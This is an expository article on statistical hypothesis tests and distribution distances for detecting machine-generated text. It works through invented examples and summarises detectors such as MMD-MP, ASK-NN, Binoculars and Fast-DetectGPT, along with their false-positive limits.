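# Statistical tests for detecting machine-generated text: paired designs, anchor distributions, and their limits

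## What it means to test whether a text source is human

Machine-generated text is writing produced by a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Detecting it means deciding, usually from the words alone, whether a person or such a program wrote something. Teachers, journals, review sites and web researchers often need to make this decision. He, Govindan and colleagues (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, sampled prose websites from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found that 20.9% of those from January to July 2026 consisted mostly of machine-generated text, a figure they regard as a lower bound.

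One way to decide whether a person wrote a text is to use a hypothesis test. The tester assumes that a person wrote it, works out what human-written texts usually look like, and rejects the assumption only if this text would be very unusual for a human writer. Many detectors instead give only a score, such as 0.87. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, object that such a score gives an accused author no claim to rebut. A test ties the score to a stated assumption and a rate of false accusations chosen in advance.

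### Documents, sources and corpora

A statistical test can help determine whether one document is machine-written, whether a source is a machine, or whether two bodies of text differ at all. People often confuse these questions, but good evidence on one can be nearly useless for another.

A teacher with a single essay faces the document question. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a hard case because the teacher cannot collect more samples. An investigator who suspects that a social network account is a bot can gather more of its posts.

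A source is whatever keeps producing text, such as a bot, an account, a website, or the set of reviews under one name. Having more text from a source makes it much easier to classify. When He, Govindan and colleagues judged each website by one page, their classifier missed 15.2% of the sites that were mostly machine-written and wrongly flagged 0.70% of the human ones. With fifteen pages per site, the figures fell to 1.5% and 0.12%. Nine in ten of their 30 trials did at least this well. The gain depends on one writer, human or machine, having produced most of the pages. A flagged site may still contain pages that a person wrote, so the verdict on the site does not establish who wrote any particular page.

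Park, Choi and Jeon (2025), in *Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?*, compared about 32,000 human reviews of Manhattan hotels with paraphrases of the same reviews by GPT-3.5, a model from OpenAI. They knew from the start which texts were human, and they tested whether the two sets, each taken as a whole, differ in structure. A positive result does not show that any particular review was machine-generated.

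Some methods estimate how much of a mixed corpus is machine-written. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) uses one that treats the corpus as a draw from the mixture $(1-\alpha)P + \alpha Q$, where $P$ is the distribution of human text, $Q$ that of machine text and $\alpha$ the machine share. It picks the $\alpha$ under which the observed sentences are most probable. An estimate of 0.2 for a set of peer reviews means that about a fifth of the text looks machine-made, but it doesn't identify which parts. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) takes this approach because detectors perform unstably on individual documents. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from one computing conference, measures vocabulary across the whole corpus for much the same reason.

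### A test on eight reviews

Suppose a moderator at a booking site suspects that a program runs one of the accounts. The moderator takes four reviews that people certainly wrote and four from the account, then counts how many words per hundred in each review appear on a list of words that language models overuse. In this invented example, the counts are 2, 3, 4 and 6 for the human reviews and 5, 7, 8 and 9 for the account's reviews.

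The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test can reject, is that the account's counts come from the same distribution as the human ones. The alternative hypothesis, which the moderator suspects, is that the account's counts tend to be higher. The test statistic is the number that summarises the evidence, here the difference between the two averages: 7.25 − 3.75 = 3.5.

A permutation test checks whether a difference of 3.5 is large by reshuffling the labels. If the null hypothesis is true, the labels "human" and "account" are arbitrary, and any four of the eight counts could equally well have been the account's. There are 70 ways to choose four counts out of eight, and only two give a difference of 3.5 or more. One is the actual assignment, and the other assigns 6, 7, 8 and 9 to the account. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme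 as the one observed, which here is 2/70, or about 0.029.

The moderator should have set the significance level, the cut-off for the p-value, before looking at the data. At the common level of 0.05, the moderator rejects the null hypothesis. If the alternative had been a difference in either direction, two mirror-image splits would also have counted, the p-value would have been 4/70, about 0.057, and the moderator would not have rejected the null hypothesis. So the moderator has to choose the alternative beforehand too.

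A false positive, or Type I error, is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. For the booking site, that means flagging a human customer. A miss, or Type II error, is the failure to reject a false null hypothesis, and power is the probability of rejecting a false one. For a given number of reviews, lowering the false positive rate makes misses more likely. *NormDetect* (2026), which concerns machine-written posts on the web, points out that a wrongly flagged person may lose a review or an account, and that platforms therefore run detectors at false positive rates as low as 0.1%. With four reviews against four, the smallest possible p-value in the moderator's test is 1/70, so at the 0.1% level the test would never flag anybody and its power would be zero. Six against six allows 924 splits, just short of the 1,000 needed, and seven against seven allows 3,432.

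Real detectors show the same trade-off. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried their test on 2,000 human texts and 2,000 GPT-4 texts from an outside benchmark. At a level of 0.01, it wrongly flagged 0.7% of the human texts and caught 45% of the machine ones. At 0.10, it caught 90.6% of the machine texts but flagged 12.7% of the human ones, somewhat more than the 10% allowed at that level.

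Reshuffling is legitimate only if the observations are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, which means that their joint distribution stays the same when someone reorders them or swaps their labels. The eight reviews may well fail this. If four different customers wrote the human reviews and a single person wrote all of the account's, that person's fondness for a few words on the list would raise all four counts together. The labels would then matter even though no machine was involved. The same goes for an account that reviews only luxury hotels. (Where every text in one set has a partner in the other, as a review has its paraphrase, the tester takes the difference within each pair and flips its sign at random instead of shuffling labels. Park and colleagues do this.)

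"Human" also needs a definition. He, Govindan and colleagues created websites by having a language model rewrite and polish human pages, and they counted these sites as human. Zhou and colleagues also had models rewrite and polish human texts, but they counted the results as machine text. Flagging such a text is therefore an error in the first study and a success in the second, so comparing their error rates directly would make little sense.

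### What a result does not show

The calculation behind the p-value of 0.029 assumed that the account is human, so the result does not mean there is a 2.9% chance that it is. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this mistake first among 25 misinterpretations. Calculating the probability that the account is human would also require an estimate of how common machine-run accounts are.

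Greenland and colleagues also stress that a p-value depends on every assumption behind the calculation, including those nobody meant to test. A small p-value shows that the data fit the assumptions badly as a whole, but not which assumption is wrong. In the example, the moderator has learned that the account's reviews differ from those four human reviews in their use of certain words. To conclude that a machine wrote them, the moderator must also assume that the four reviews cover the range of ways genuine customers write.

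Failing to reject shows even less. Suppose the moderator had only two reviews of each kind. There are six ways to split four counts between the two kinds, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. The account would pass at the 0.05 level however mechanical its prose, so passing is no evidence of a human author. More data reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a large p-value means that the text would not be unusual for a person, and it might not be unusual for a well-prompted model either.

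Researchers, including Park and colleagues, often write that they "accept" a null hypothesis, which makes it easy to forget that failing to reject a hypothesis does not show it is true. *Statistical significance and its critics* notes that Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of hypothesis testing, used the word only as shorthand for "do not reject". A tester who wants positive evidence of similarity needs another method. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends equivalence tests, among other methods. In an equivalence test, the tester first states how large a difference would matter, then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large.

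### Tokens, temperature and embeddings

The moderator's word list is a crude statistic. Better ones draw on the way language models produce text. A model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program then picks a token, usually by a random draw from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the whole step. In the form that Zhou and colleagues give, the probability of token $x$ with logit $\ell(x)$ is

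$$q(x) = \frac{\exp(\ell(x)/\tau)}{\sum_{y}\exp(\ell(y)/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that the user or operator of the model can change. Take a vocabulary of just three words that might follow "The room was", with logits 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | "clean" (logit 2) | "cozy" (logit 1) | "loud" (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
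| 0.7 | 77% | 18% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 56% | 29% | 15% |

At a low temperature, the model almost always picks the most probable word, and at a high one it picks unlikely words more often. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) likewise describes low-temperature output as more deterministic. Park and colleagues illustrate the effect with a short review that calls a hotel "basic, clean and comfortable". GPT-3.5's paraphrase at temperature 0.1 stays close to the original, with "clean and cozy accommodations". At 1.5, it writes that the hotel "exceeded my expectations" and that the staff are friendly, although the original never mentions the staff. This single example shows only that a paraphrase can change the content as well as the style.

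To score existing text, a tester feeds it into a model, reads off the probability of each token that actually comes next, and adds up the logarithms. Machine text tends to score higher than human text on statistics like this, because models mostly choose tokens that models rate as likely. Zhou and colleagues warn that logits alone no longer separate the two consistently when the machine text is sampled at high temperatures.

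An embedding represents a whole text as a single point, discarding the token-by-token detail. A separate model converts the text into a fixed-length list of numbers, and is trained to place similar texts close together. Park and colleagues use an OpenAI model that returns 1,536 numbers per text, scaled so that every point lies at distance 1 from the origin. With only two numbers per text, a review might be at (0.6, 0.8), its paraphrase at (0.8, 0.6) and a news story at (−0.8, 0.6). The review is then about 0.28 from its paraphrase and 1.41 from the news story. A tester can measure distances between points and group them into clusters. However, embeddings depend strongly on what a text is about, so two sets of points can lie apart because their topics differ, regardless of who wrote the texts.

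### Indirect and direct evidence

Indirect detection means inferring that a text is machine-generated from statistical traces that nobody put there on purpose, such as word counts, token probabilities and embeddings. It does not rely on a watermark or a record of how the text was made.

A watermark is a pattern that a model's developer plants in its output by using a secret key to steer the random choice of tokens. Readers do not notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can run a hypothesis test for it, with "no watermark" as the null hypothesis. The key determines how text without the watermark should behave. Ghosal and colleagues note that this null hypothesis holds whatever the input text is like, so a person who writes in plain or second-language English runs no extra risk of being wrongly flagged. An indirect test has no such guarantee and has to learn from samples how people write.

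Records of the writing process can be even more direct evidence. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia list edit histories, disclosures and logs from approved tools, and observe that a sufficiently complete record changes the task from statistical reconstruction to verification. But someone must have kept the log or embedded the watermark, so for text of unknown origin there is often only indirect evidence. A text may lack a watermark because a human wrote it, because the model that generated it never added one, or because paraphrasing removed it.

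### What every test needs

Each of these tests has a statistic, a reference to compare the text with, and a null distribution, which is the spread of values the statistic takes when the null hypothesis is true.

| Test | Statistic | Compared with | Null distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight reviews | Difference between average word counts | Four human reviews | All 70 ways of assigning the labels |
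| Zhou and colleagues, one document | Score that a trained model computes token by token | Human texts of the same category | Scores of those human texts |
| Park and colleagues, whole corpora | Average difference between paired distances, adjusted for skew | A second set of texts, through a shared anchor dataset | Random sign flips of the differences |
| Watermark check | Agreement between the tokens and the key | Text without the mark | Calculation or simulation based on the key |

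Zhou and colleagues' null distribution is the simplest to use. If $k$ of $m$ human texts score higher than a new text, the new text's p-value is $(k + 1)/(m + 1)$. For example, if 9 of 999 human texts score higher, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01.

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia say the tester should also name the population for which that distribution is meant to hold. If the 999 texts are newspaper articles, a p-value of 0.01 means that about one human newspaper article in a hundred scores this high. For hotel reviews or student essays, the true rate could be several times larger or smaller, and the tester could not tell from the calculation.

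## Measuring how far apart two bodies of text are

In the test on eight reviews, the moderator compared two averages. Two sources can share an average and still differ, for instance if one uses the listed words in bursts. Many detectors use a more general measure of the distance between two probability distributions as a statistic.

Suppose the moderator now counts the listed words in each sentence. In human reviews, 50% of sentences contain none, 30% contain one and 20% contain two. In machine-written reviews, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The human distribution over the counts 0, 1 and 2 is then $P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, and the machine distribution is $Q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$. Assume for now that the moderator knows both exactly.

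### Comparing probabilities point by point

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

In the example, this is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. The same gap appears in the share of sentences with at least one listed word, which is 60% for machine sentences and 50% for human ones. If the moderator judges a single sentence by its count of listed words, no rule can flag machine sentences at a rate more than 10 percentage points above the rate for human ones.

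Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, taken under the first distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

A human sentence with no listed words contributes ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223, a sentence with one contributes 0, and a sentence with two contributes ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.405. The weighted average is about 0.030 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. KL(Q‖P), which averages over machine sentences instead, is 0.032, so KL is not symmetric.

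The asymmetry is much larger for a model that never puts two listed words in a sentence, such as one with distribution (0.6, 0.4, 0). KL from P to this model contains the term 0.2 × ln(0.2/0), which is infinite. KL in the other direction is only 0.224, because an outcome that the model never produces adds nothing to the sum. The infinite value means that one sentence with two listed words proves that this model did not write it. KL from P would still be infinite if people wrote such sentences once in a million, although TV could then be as small as one in a million.

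Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinities by comparing each distribution with their midpoint $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

It is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693. Here it is 0.0078.

### Taking similarity into account

TV, KL and Jensen-Shannon do not depend on how far apart the points are. If every sentence with two listed words in both texts had 200 instead, all three would stay the same. This is a drawback for embeddings, where most of the information is in the distances between points.

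Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W(P,Q) = \min_{\gamma}\sum_{x,y}|x-y|\,\gamma(x,y)$$

where $\gamma(x,y)$ is the mass moved from $x$ to $y$, and the minimum runs over all plans that turn P into Q. In the example, 0.1 of the mass has to travel from 0 to 2, so the distance is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 words. With 200 in place of 2, it would be 20. The units therefore matter, and a few very odd texts can dominate the result.

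Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that gives the similarity of two observations. It compares average similarity within each distribution with average similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y)$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from P, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from Q. An equivalent definition, which *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives, is the largest difference between the averages of any function in a limited class that the kernel determines.

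With the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-(x-y)^2/2)$, MMD in the example is about 0.13. Making the kernel ten times wider lowers MMD to 0.02, because 0 and 2 then count as nearly the same. The kernel $k(x,y) = xy$ compares only averages, so MMD is zero between P and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), which both average 0.7 words, although their TV is 0.2.

The table compares P with three alternatives. In the middle one, the extra listed words turn up as ones instead of twos.

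| Distance from P | Q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| KL, P first | 0.030 | 0.025 | infinite |
| KL, P second | 0.032 | 0.026 | 0.224 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.0078 | 0.0064 | 0.075 |
| Wasserstein | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 1 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

### How much data a given distance requires

KL has a direct link to testing, which statisticians call Stein's lemma. Let P be the null hypothesis, fix the false positive rate, and collect $n$ independent observations. As $n$ grows, the miss rate of the best possible test falls roughly as

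$$\exp\bigl(-n\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\bigr)$$

In the example, a miss rate of 1% requires $n$ = ln(100)/0.0305, or about 150 sentences.

This figure is optimistic. The lemma describes how fast misses decline in the long run, where the false positive rate drops out of the formula, but at a few hundred observations that rate still matters a good deal. The normal approximation gives a requirement of about 250 sentences for a false positive rate of 5% and about 460 for a rate of 0.1%. Both figures also assume that sentences are independent, so several sentences from one review provide less evidence than the same number from separate reviews.

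The KL is infinite for the model that never writes two listed words in a sentence, and the moderator can reject the human hypothesis whenever none of the $n$ sentences contains two listed words. This test never misses the model, and it wrongly flags a human source with probability $0.8^n$, which is 4.4% for 14 sentences.

### Estimating a distance from text

In practice, nobody knows P and Q for whole texts. The easiest case is two language models, since a tester can compute the probability each gives to any string. Even then, KL is a sum over infinitely many strings. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes the usual workaround, which is to draw strings from one model and average the log ratios. The estimate is right on average, but it varies widely and can be negative, which the true KL never is.

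This happens easily in the three-point example, where five human sentences with counts 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2 give an average of −0.073. Measuring a small distance accurately takes far more data than choosing between two known distributions. 250 sentences are enough for the moderator to tell P from Q, but getting the standard error down to a tenth of the true value would take about 6,000.

Amini and colleagues reduce the variance by computing the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in the randomly drawn strings, instead of using only the token that was drawn. They prove that the variance is never higher than with the simple method. It was substantially lower in their experiment, which compared GPT-2 before and after it was trained to write positive film reviews.

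The tester cannot look up such probabilities for human writing and has to estimate them from a sample. The shares in a sample are poor estimates when there are many possible values. If a vocabulary had 50,000 equally common words, two samples of 1,000 words from the same source would have only about 20 words in common, and the TV between them would be about 0.98. Real vocabularies are less extreme because some words are very common, but the problem remains for long sentences, almost all of which are unique.

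A word that occurs in one sample and not in the other also makes the estimated KL infinite. A common remedy is to add a small constant to every probability and rescale, which *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) does where necessary. The result depends on the constant. For P and (0.6, 0.4, 0), adding 0.01 gives a KL of 0.45, while adding 0.0001 gives 1.34.

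Small samples also bias these distances upwards. If the moderator draws two samples of 100 sentences from P, the TV between them averages about 0.077, although the true distance is zero. With 10,000 sentences in each sample, the average falls to about 0.008.

The embeddings of two sets of different texts almost never share a point, so the TV distance computed directly from the points is 1, even if the same person wrote both sets. Wasserstein distance is still usable, but with $n$ texts in $d$ dimensions its error can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$, so halving the error in 64 dimensions could take $2^{64}$ times as many texts.

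MMD is easier to estimate. For $n$ texts from one source and $m$ from the other, *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* gives the unbiased estimate

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq i'}k(X_i,X_{i'}) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j\neq j'}k(Y_j,Y_{j'}) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(X_i,Y_j)$$

The sums leave out each text's similarity to itself. Including it would push the estimate upwards, because a text is maximally similar to itself under a Gaussian kernel. An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to be useful, and *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) argues that tests using MMD lose power as the number of dimensions grows.

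Another option is to simplify the data first. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, compresses each text's embedding to 64 numbers and treats each set of texts as a Gaussian distribution. KL and a version of Wasserstein distance that uses squared distances can then be calculated from the means and covariances alone. They don't reflect any other difference between the sets, such as one of them splitting into two clusters.

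*Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence* introduces SurpMark, a detector that reduces the vocabulary instead. It replaces each token with its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it, and sorts the surprisals into a few levels. It then counts how often each level follows another and compares these frequencies with those of human and machine texts, using a generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence. A table of transitions between a few levels is much easier to estimate than a distribution over sentences, but it does not record which words the writer chose.

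### Reducing each text to one number

Many detectors go further and reduce each text to a single score. Distances between two sets of scores are easy to estimate, but the reduction can lower TV, KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence, never raise them, and it may remove the difference entirely. Suppose the moderator records only whether a sentence contains exactly one listed word. This is true of 30% of human sentences and 30% of machine sentences, so every distance between the two sets of records is zero. A small distance between scores may therefore reflect a poor choice of score.

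In *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?*, Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues (2024) assessed collections of human and machine texts. They computed each text's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its token embeddings vary. They then compared the human and machine distributions of this dimension by taking the absolute difference between the KL divergence from human to machine and the KL divergence from machine to human. They read a low value as a sign that the texts are almost indistinguishable.

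One multilingual collection, from the SemEval 2024 competition, had a value of only 0.001, yet a classifier trained on the texts themselves reached an F1 score of 0.994. F1 combines the share of machine texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. A collection from the PAN 2024 competition had a value of 0.053, but the same kind of classifier reached an F1 of only 0.826.

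The formula is part of the problem, because the difference between the two directions of KL can be zero even when the distributions are far apart. For example, P and its mirror image (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) have a TV of 0.3, but their KL is 0.275 in both directions, so the difference is zero.

### Why a distance is not yet a test

Suppose the moderator compares 100 sentences from known customers with 100 from the suspicious account and finds a TV of 0.1. That equals the true distance between P and Q, but two samples of this size from the same source are 0.077 apart on average, so 0.1 would not be unusual even if the sources were the same. With 10,000 sentences on each side, the same 0.1 would be overwhelming evidence of a difference. To use a distance as a test, the moderator needs its null distribution, which can be estimated by, for example, reshuffling the labels as with the eight reviews. Park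 and colleagues report KL and Wasserstein distances for their hotel reviews alongside their test.

A distance well beyond sampling noise does not necessarily mean that a machine wrote either body of text. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) computes Wasserstein distances between collections of human-written text, using the ten features that best separate human from machine writing. The distances are larger when a comparison involves certain collections, including short stories and fiction written to prompts, mainly in length features such as token and syllable counts.

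### Sampling settings and detectability

Dubois and colleagues tested a version of the idea that machine text becomes easier to detect as its distribution moves further from some baseline. They took 2,000 human texts from 11 domains and had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, write a counterpart to each from the same prompt under each of 37 sampling settings. Some settings changed the temperature, while others restricted sampling to the most probable tokens or imposed a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely.

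They then ran two detectors that need no training, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT. Both measure how surprising a text is to one language model, relative to the level expected from a second model's predictions, and both treat unsurprising text as machine-like. The results below are given as AUROC, the probability that a random machine text gets a more machine-like score than a random human text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human texts had a perplexity of 14.3. Perplexity is a measure of surprise, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would be choosing among at each step.

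| Setting | Perplexity | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.993 | 0.947 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.945 | 0.873 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 14,476 | 0.002 | 0.167 |
| 1,000 most probable tokens only | 74 | 0.636 | 0.756 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 108 | 0.071 | 0.444 |

With an AUROC of 0.002, Binoculars separated the texts almost perfectly but in the wrong direction, because the machine text was now far more surprising than the human text. Dubois and colleagues note that a second threshold for very high scores would fix this. The text at these temperatures is often nonsense anyway. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC of 0.444 under a mild repetition penalty is a more serious failure, because its scores for human and machine texts overlap almost completely.

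Dubois and colleagues also measured the total variation distance (TV) between the model's original next-token distribution and its distribution under each setting. Across the settings, TV had almost no correlation with AUROC (−0.06 for Binoculars and +0.05 for Fast-DetectGPT). Restricting the draw to a few tokens changes the distribution a great deal and makes the text easy to detect. A high temperature also changes the distribution, but these detectors then score the text as human. The KL divergence between the two models inside each detector predicted AUROC much better, with correlations of −0.85 and −0.90. The detectors score text as more human when their two models' predictions differ more, and the settings that are hard to detect produce text on which those predictions differ.

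These correlations use the TV between a model and an altered version of itself, so they do not show how the distance between human and machine text relates to detectability. The analysis also treats an AUROC near 0 as the worst possible outcome, although the scores are then well separated. *Detecting the Machine* likewise found no clear relation when it compared Wasserstein distances between sets of embeddings with the loss of AUROC on text from other language models. Its two rank correlations were −0.37 and −0.32 (p = 0.070 and 0.117), and the negative sign would mean that larger distances go with smaller losses.

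A trained classifier performed much better across the sampling settings. Dubois and colleagues trained one on machine texts from all 37 settings, and it was at least 95% accurate on each. They then changed only the human test texts, replacing BBC news articles with news articles from Common Crawl, and average accuracy fell to 72%.

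## Comparing a text with reference samples

A tester who has a reference sample of human texts can turn a distance between embeddings into a statistical test by reshuffling labels. With a second reference sample, of machine texts, the tester can also test a different null hypothesis.

### The kernel two-sample test

A kernel two-sample test uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average similarity within and between two samples, as its statistic. The null hypothesis is that the reference texts and the texts under test come from the same distribution. The tester does the following:

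1. Convert every text into an embedding.
2. Compute the squared MMD between the reference texts and the texts under test.
3. Pool all the texts, deal them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and compute the squared MMD again. Repeat this many times.
4. Count how many of the results, including the original one, are at least as large as the original. Their share is the p-value.

The eight reviews from the booking site are few enough to try every split. This example uses word counts in place of embeddings and the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-(x-y)^2/8)$, which has a width of 2. The unbiased estimate of squared MMD between the human counts (2, 3, 4, 6) and the account's counts (5, 7, 8, 9) is 0.49. Only four of the 70 splits give 0.49 or more: the actual split, the split that puts the four lowest counts together (0.92), and the mirror images of these two. The p-value is therefore 4/70, or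 0.057, the same as in a two-sided test of the difference between averages. MMD doesn't distinguish higher counts from lower ones, so a moderator who suspects only *higher* counts loses some power by using it. But it can detect differences that leave the average unchanged, such as an account whose reviews are unusually alike.

### MMD-MP and the choice of kernel

The kernel determines which differences the test can detect, and a poor choice greatly reduces the test's power. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, ran kernel tests on HC3, a collection of questions with answers from people and from ChatGPT. The test's power against ChatGPT's answers was 27% with a Gaussian kernel of tuned width and 91% with a deep kernel, which passes the embeddings through a trained neural network before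 comparing them.

Deep kernels are usually trained to maximise the squared MMD between human and machine training texts, divided by the standard deviation of its estimate, because the test's power grows with this ratio. The training texts must be different from the texts in the test. Otherwise the kernel would be fitted to the actual split but not to the reshuffled ones, and the p-value would come out too small.

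Zhang and colleagues noticed a problem when several language models had written the machine texts. Squared MMD grows with the similarity among machine texts, so training pulls all of them into one cluster. Such clustering is reasonable for texts by one model, but texts by several models can differ greatly in style, and forcing them together made the estimate much more variable. It also had a bad effect on the human texts, since the same network processes both kinds.

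Their method, MMD-MP (for "multi-population"), leaves the similarity among machine texts out of the training objective. With $X$ and $X'$ for human texts and $Y$ for a machine text, the network maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y)$$

divided by the standard deviation of its estimate. Human texts still have to cluster, and machine texts have to lie far from them, but the machine texts no longer need to resemble each other. For the test itself, Zhang and colleagues go back to the full MMD, because the shortened formula is negative instead of zero when the two distributions are equal.

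| Machine texts under test | Power, ordinary deep kernel | Power, MMD-MP |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 91% | 92% |
| ChatGPT and two GPT-2 models | 62% | 80% |
| GPT-Neo-L, absent from training | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-J-6B, absent from training | 32% | 60% |
| GPT4All-J, absent from training | 51% | 78% |

The change hardly matters with a single model, but it adds 18 to 28 percentage points with several models or with new ones. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

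Zhang and colleagues compute the p-value as the share of reshuffled results that are at least as large as the original, without counting the original itself. This p-value can be exactly zero, which no finite number of shuffles justifies. For a single sentence, they drop the p-value and use the distance from the reference sample as a score. On ChatGPT's sentences, this score reached an AUROC of 0.962, no better than a classifier with the same network.

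### ASK-NN and the neighbours of the reference texts

A tester can look at which texts lie next to each other instead of using a kernel. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) treats the reference sample as an "anchor distribution". (Park and colleagues use "anchor" differently, for a dataset onto which they map two others.) The tester pools the embeddings of both samples, finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of every reference text, and counts how many of those neighbours are also reference texts. The tester does not count the neighbours of the texts under test.

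If both samples come from the same distribution, the labels are arbitrary. Let there be $n_1$ reference texts and $n$ texts in all. Any neighbour of a reference text is then one of $n-1$ other texts, of which $n_1-1$ are reference texts, so the expected count is

$$k\,\frac{n_1(n_1-1)}{n-1}$$

For 50 texts on each side and $k=1$, the expected count is 50 × 49/99, or about 24.7. A much higher count means that the reference texts mostly cluster together, apart from the texts under test.

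Zakharov and colleagues also give an exact formula for the variance of the count. It depends on how many texts are each other's nearest neighbours and on how much texts differ in the number of times they are another text's nearest neighbour. Suppose that 60 of the 100 texts belong to mutual pairs, and that the number of times a text is another's nearest neighbour has a variance of 0.6. The standard deviation of the count is then 3.7. If the count is normally distributed, the tester can reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level when the count reaches 31.

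Zakharov and colleagues took human-written and GPT-4 abstracts from RAID, a large benchmark of machine text, and converted them into embeddings with a general-purpose model. Most of the tests they tried, including ASK-NN, rarely missed the difference once the samples were of moderate size. But when the cut-off came from the normal curve, ASK-NN's false positive rate could stray from the intended 5%. When they set the cut-off by reshuffling the labels instead, the false positive rate stayed close to 5% and the test still had strong power. The statistic's mean and variance under reshuffling are exact for any embeddings, so the problem was probably the normal curve, which is accurate only for large samples.

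ASK-NN also rejects only when the count is high, a weakness that reshuffling does not remove. In simulations with up to 2,500 dimensions, it did better than every rival when the sample under test was more spread out than the reference sample. Zakharov and colleagues did not try the opposite case. In many dimensions, a point from a wide distribution usually lies closer to points from a narrow distribution with the same centre than to points from its own. If a model's texts are more alike than human texts, the nearest neighbours of the human texts may therefore be machine texts. The count would then fall below 24.7, and the test would miss a large difference. The paper proves that ASK-NN eventually detects any difference as the samples grow without limit, but the proof assumes a fixed number of dimensions.

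### A different kind of human

The null hypothesis in all these tests is that the text comes from the same distribution as the human texts in the reference sample. This is false if a machine wrote the text, but also if a person wrote it and writes differently from the people in the sample.

Song, Yuan and colleagues (2025), two of whom helped develop MMD-MP, report in *Deep Kernel Relative Test for Machine-Generated Text Detection* that an MMD-MP test flagged human text far more often when it came from a different dataset than the reference sample. They trained the kernel on HC3, used human answers from HC3 as the reference sample, and tested 512-token passages at a significance level of 0.05. The test flagged 10% of human passages from HC3 and 88% of those from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, where the human answers are much shorter than in HC3.

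In a sense, the 88% rejection rate is correct, because the two sets of human answers come from different distributions and a powerful test should detect that. But a user who reads each rejection as "a machine wrote this" would have wrongly labeled nearly nine in ten of these passages as machine-written. A stricter significance level offers little protection, because it limits false rejections only when the null hypothesis is true. Testing more text makes this error more likely, since the power to detect *any* difference grows with the amount of data. The only real remedy within this design is a reference sample that contains writing like the suspect's, which a teacher with one unusual student may be unable to find.

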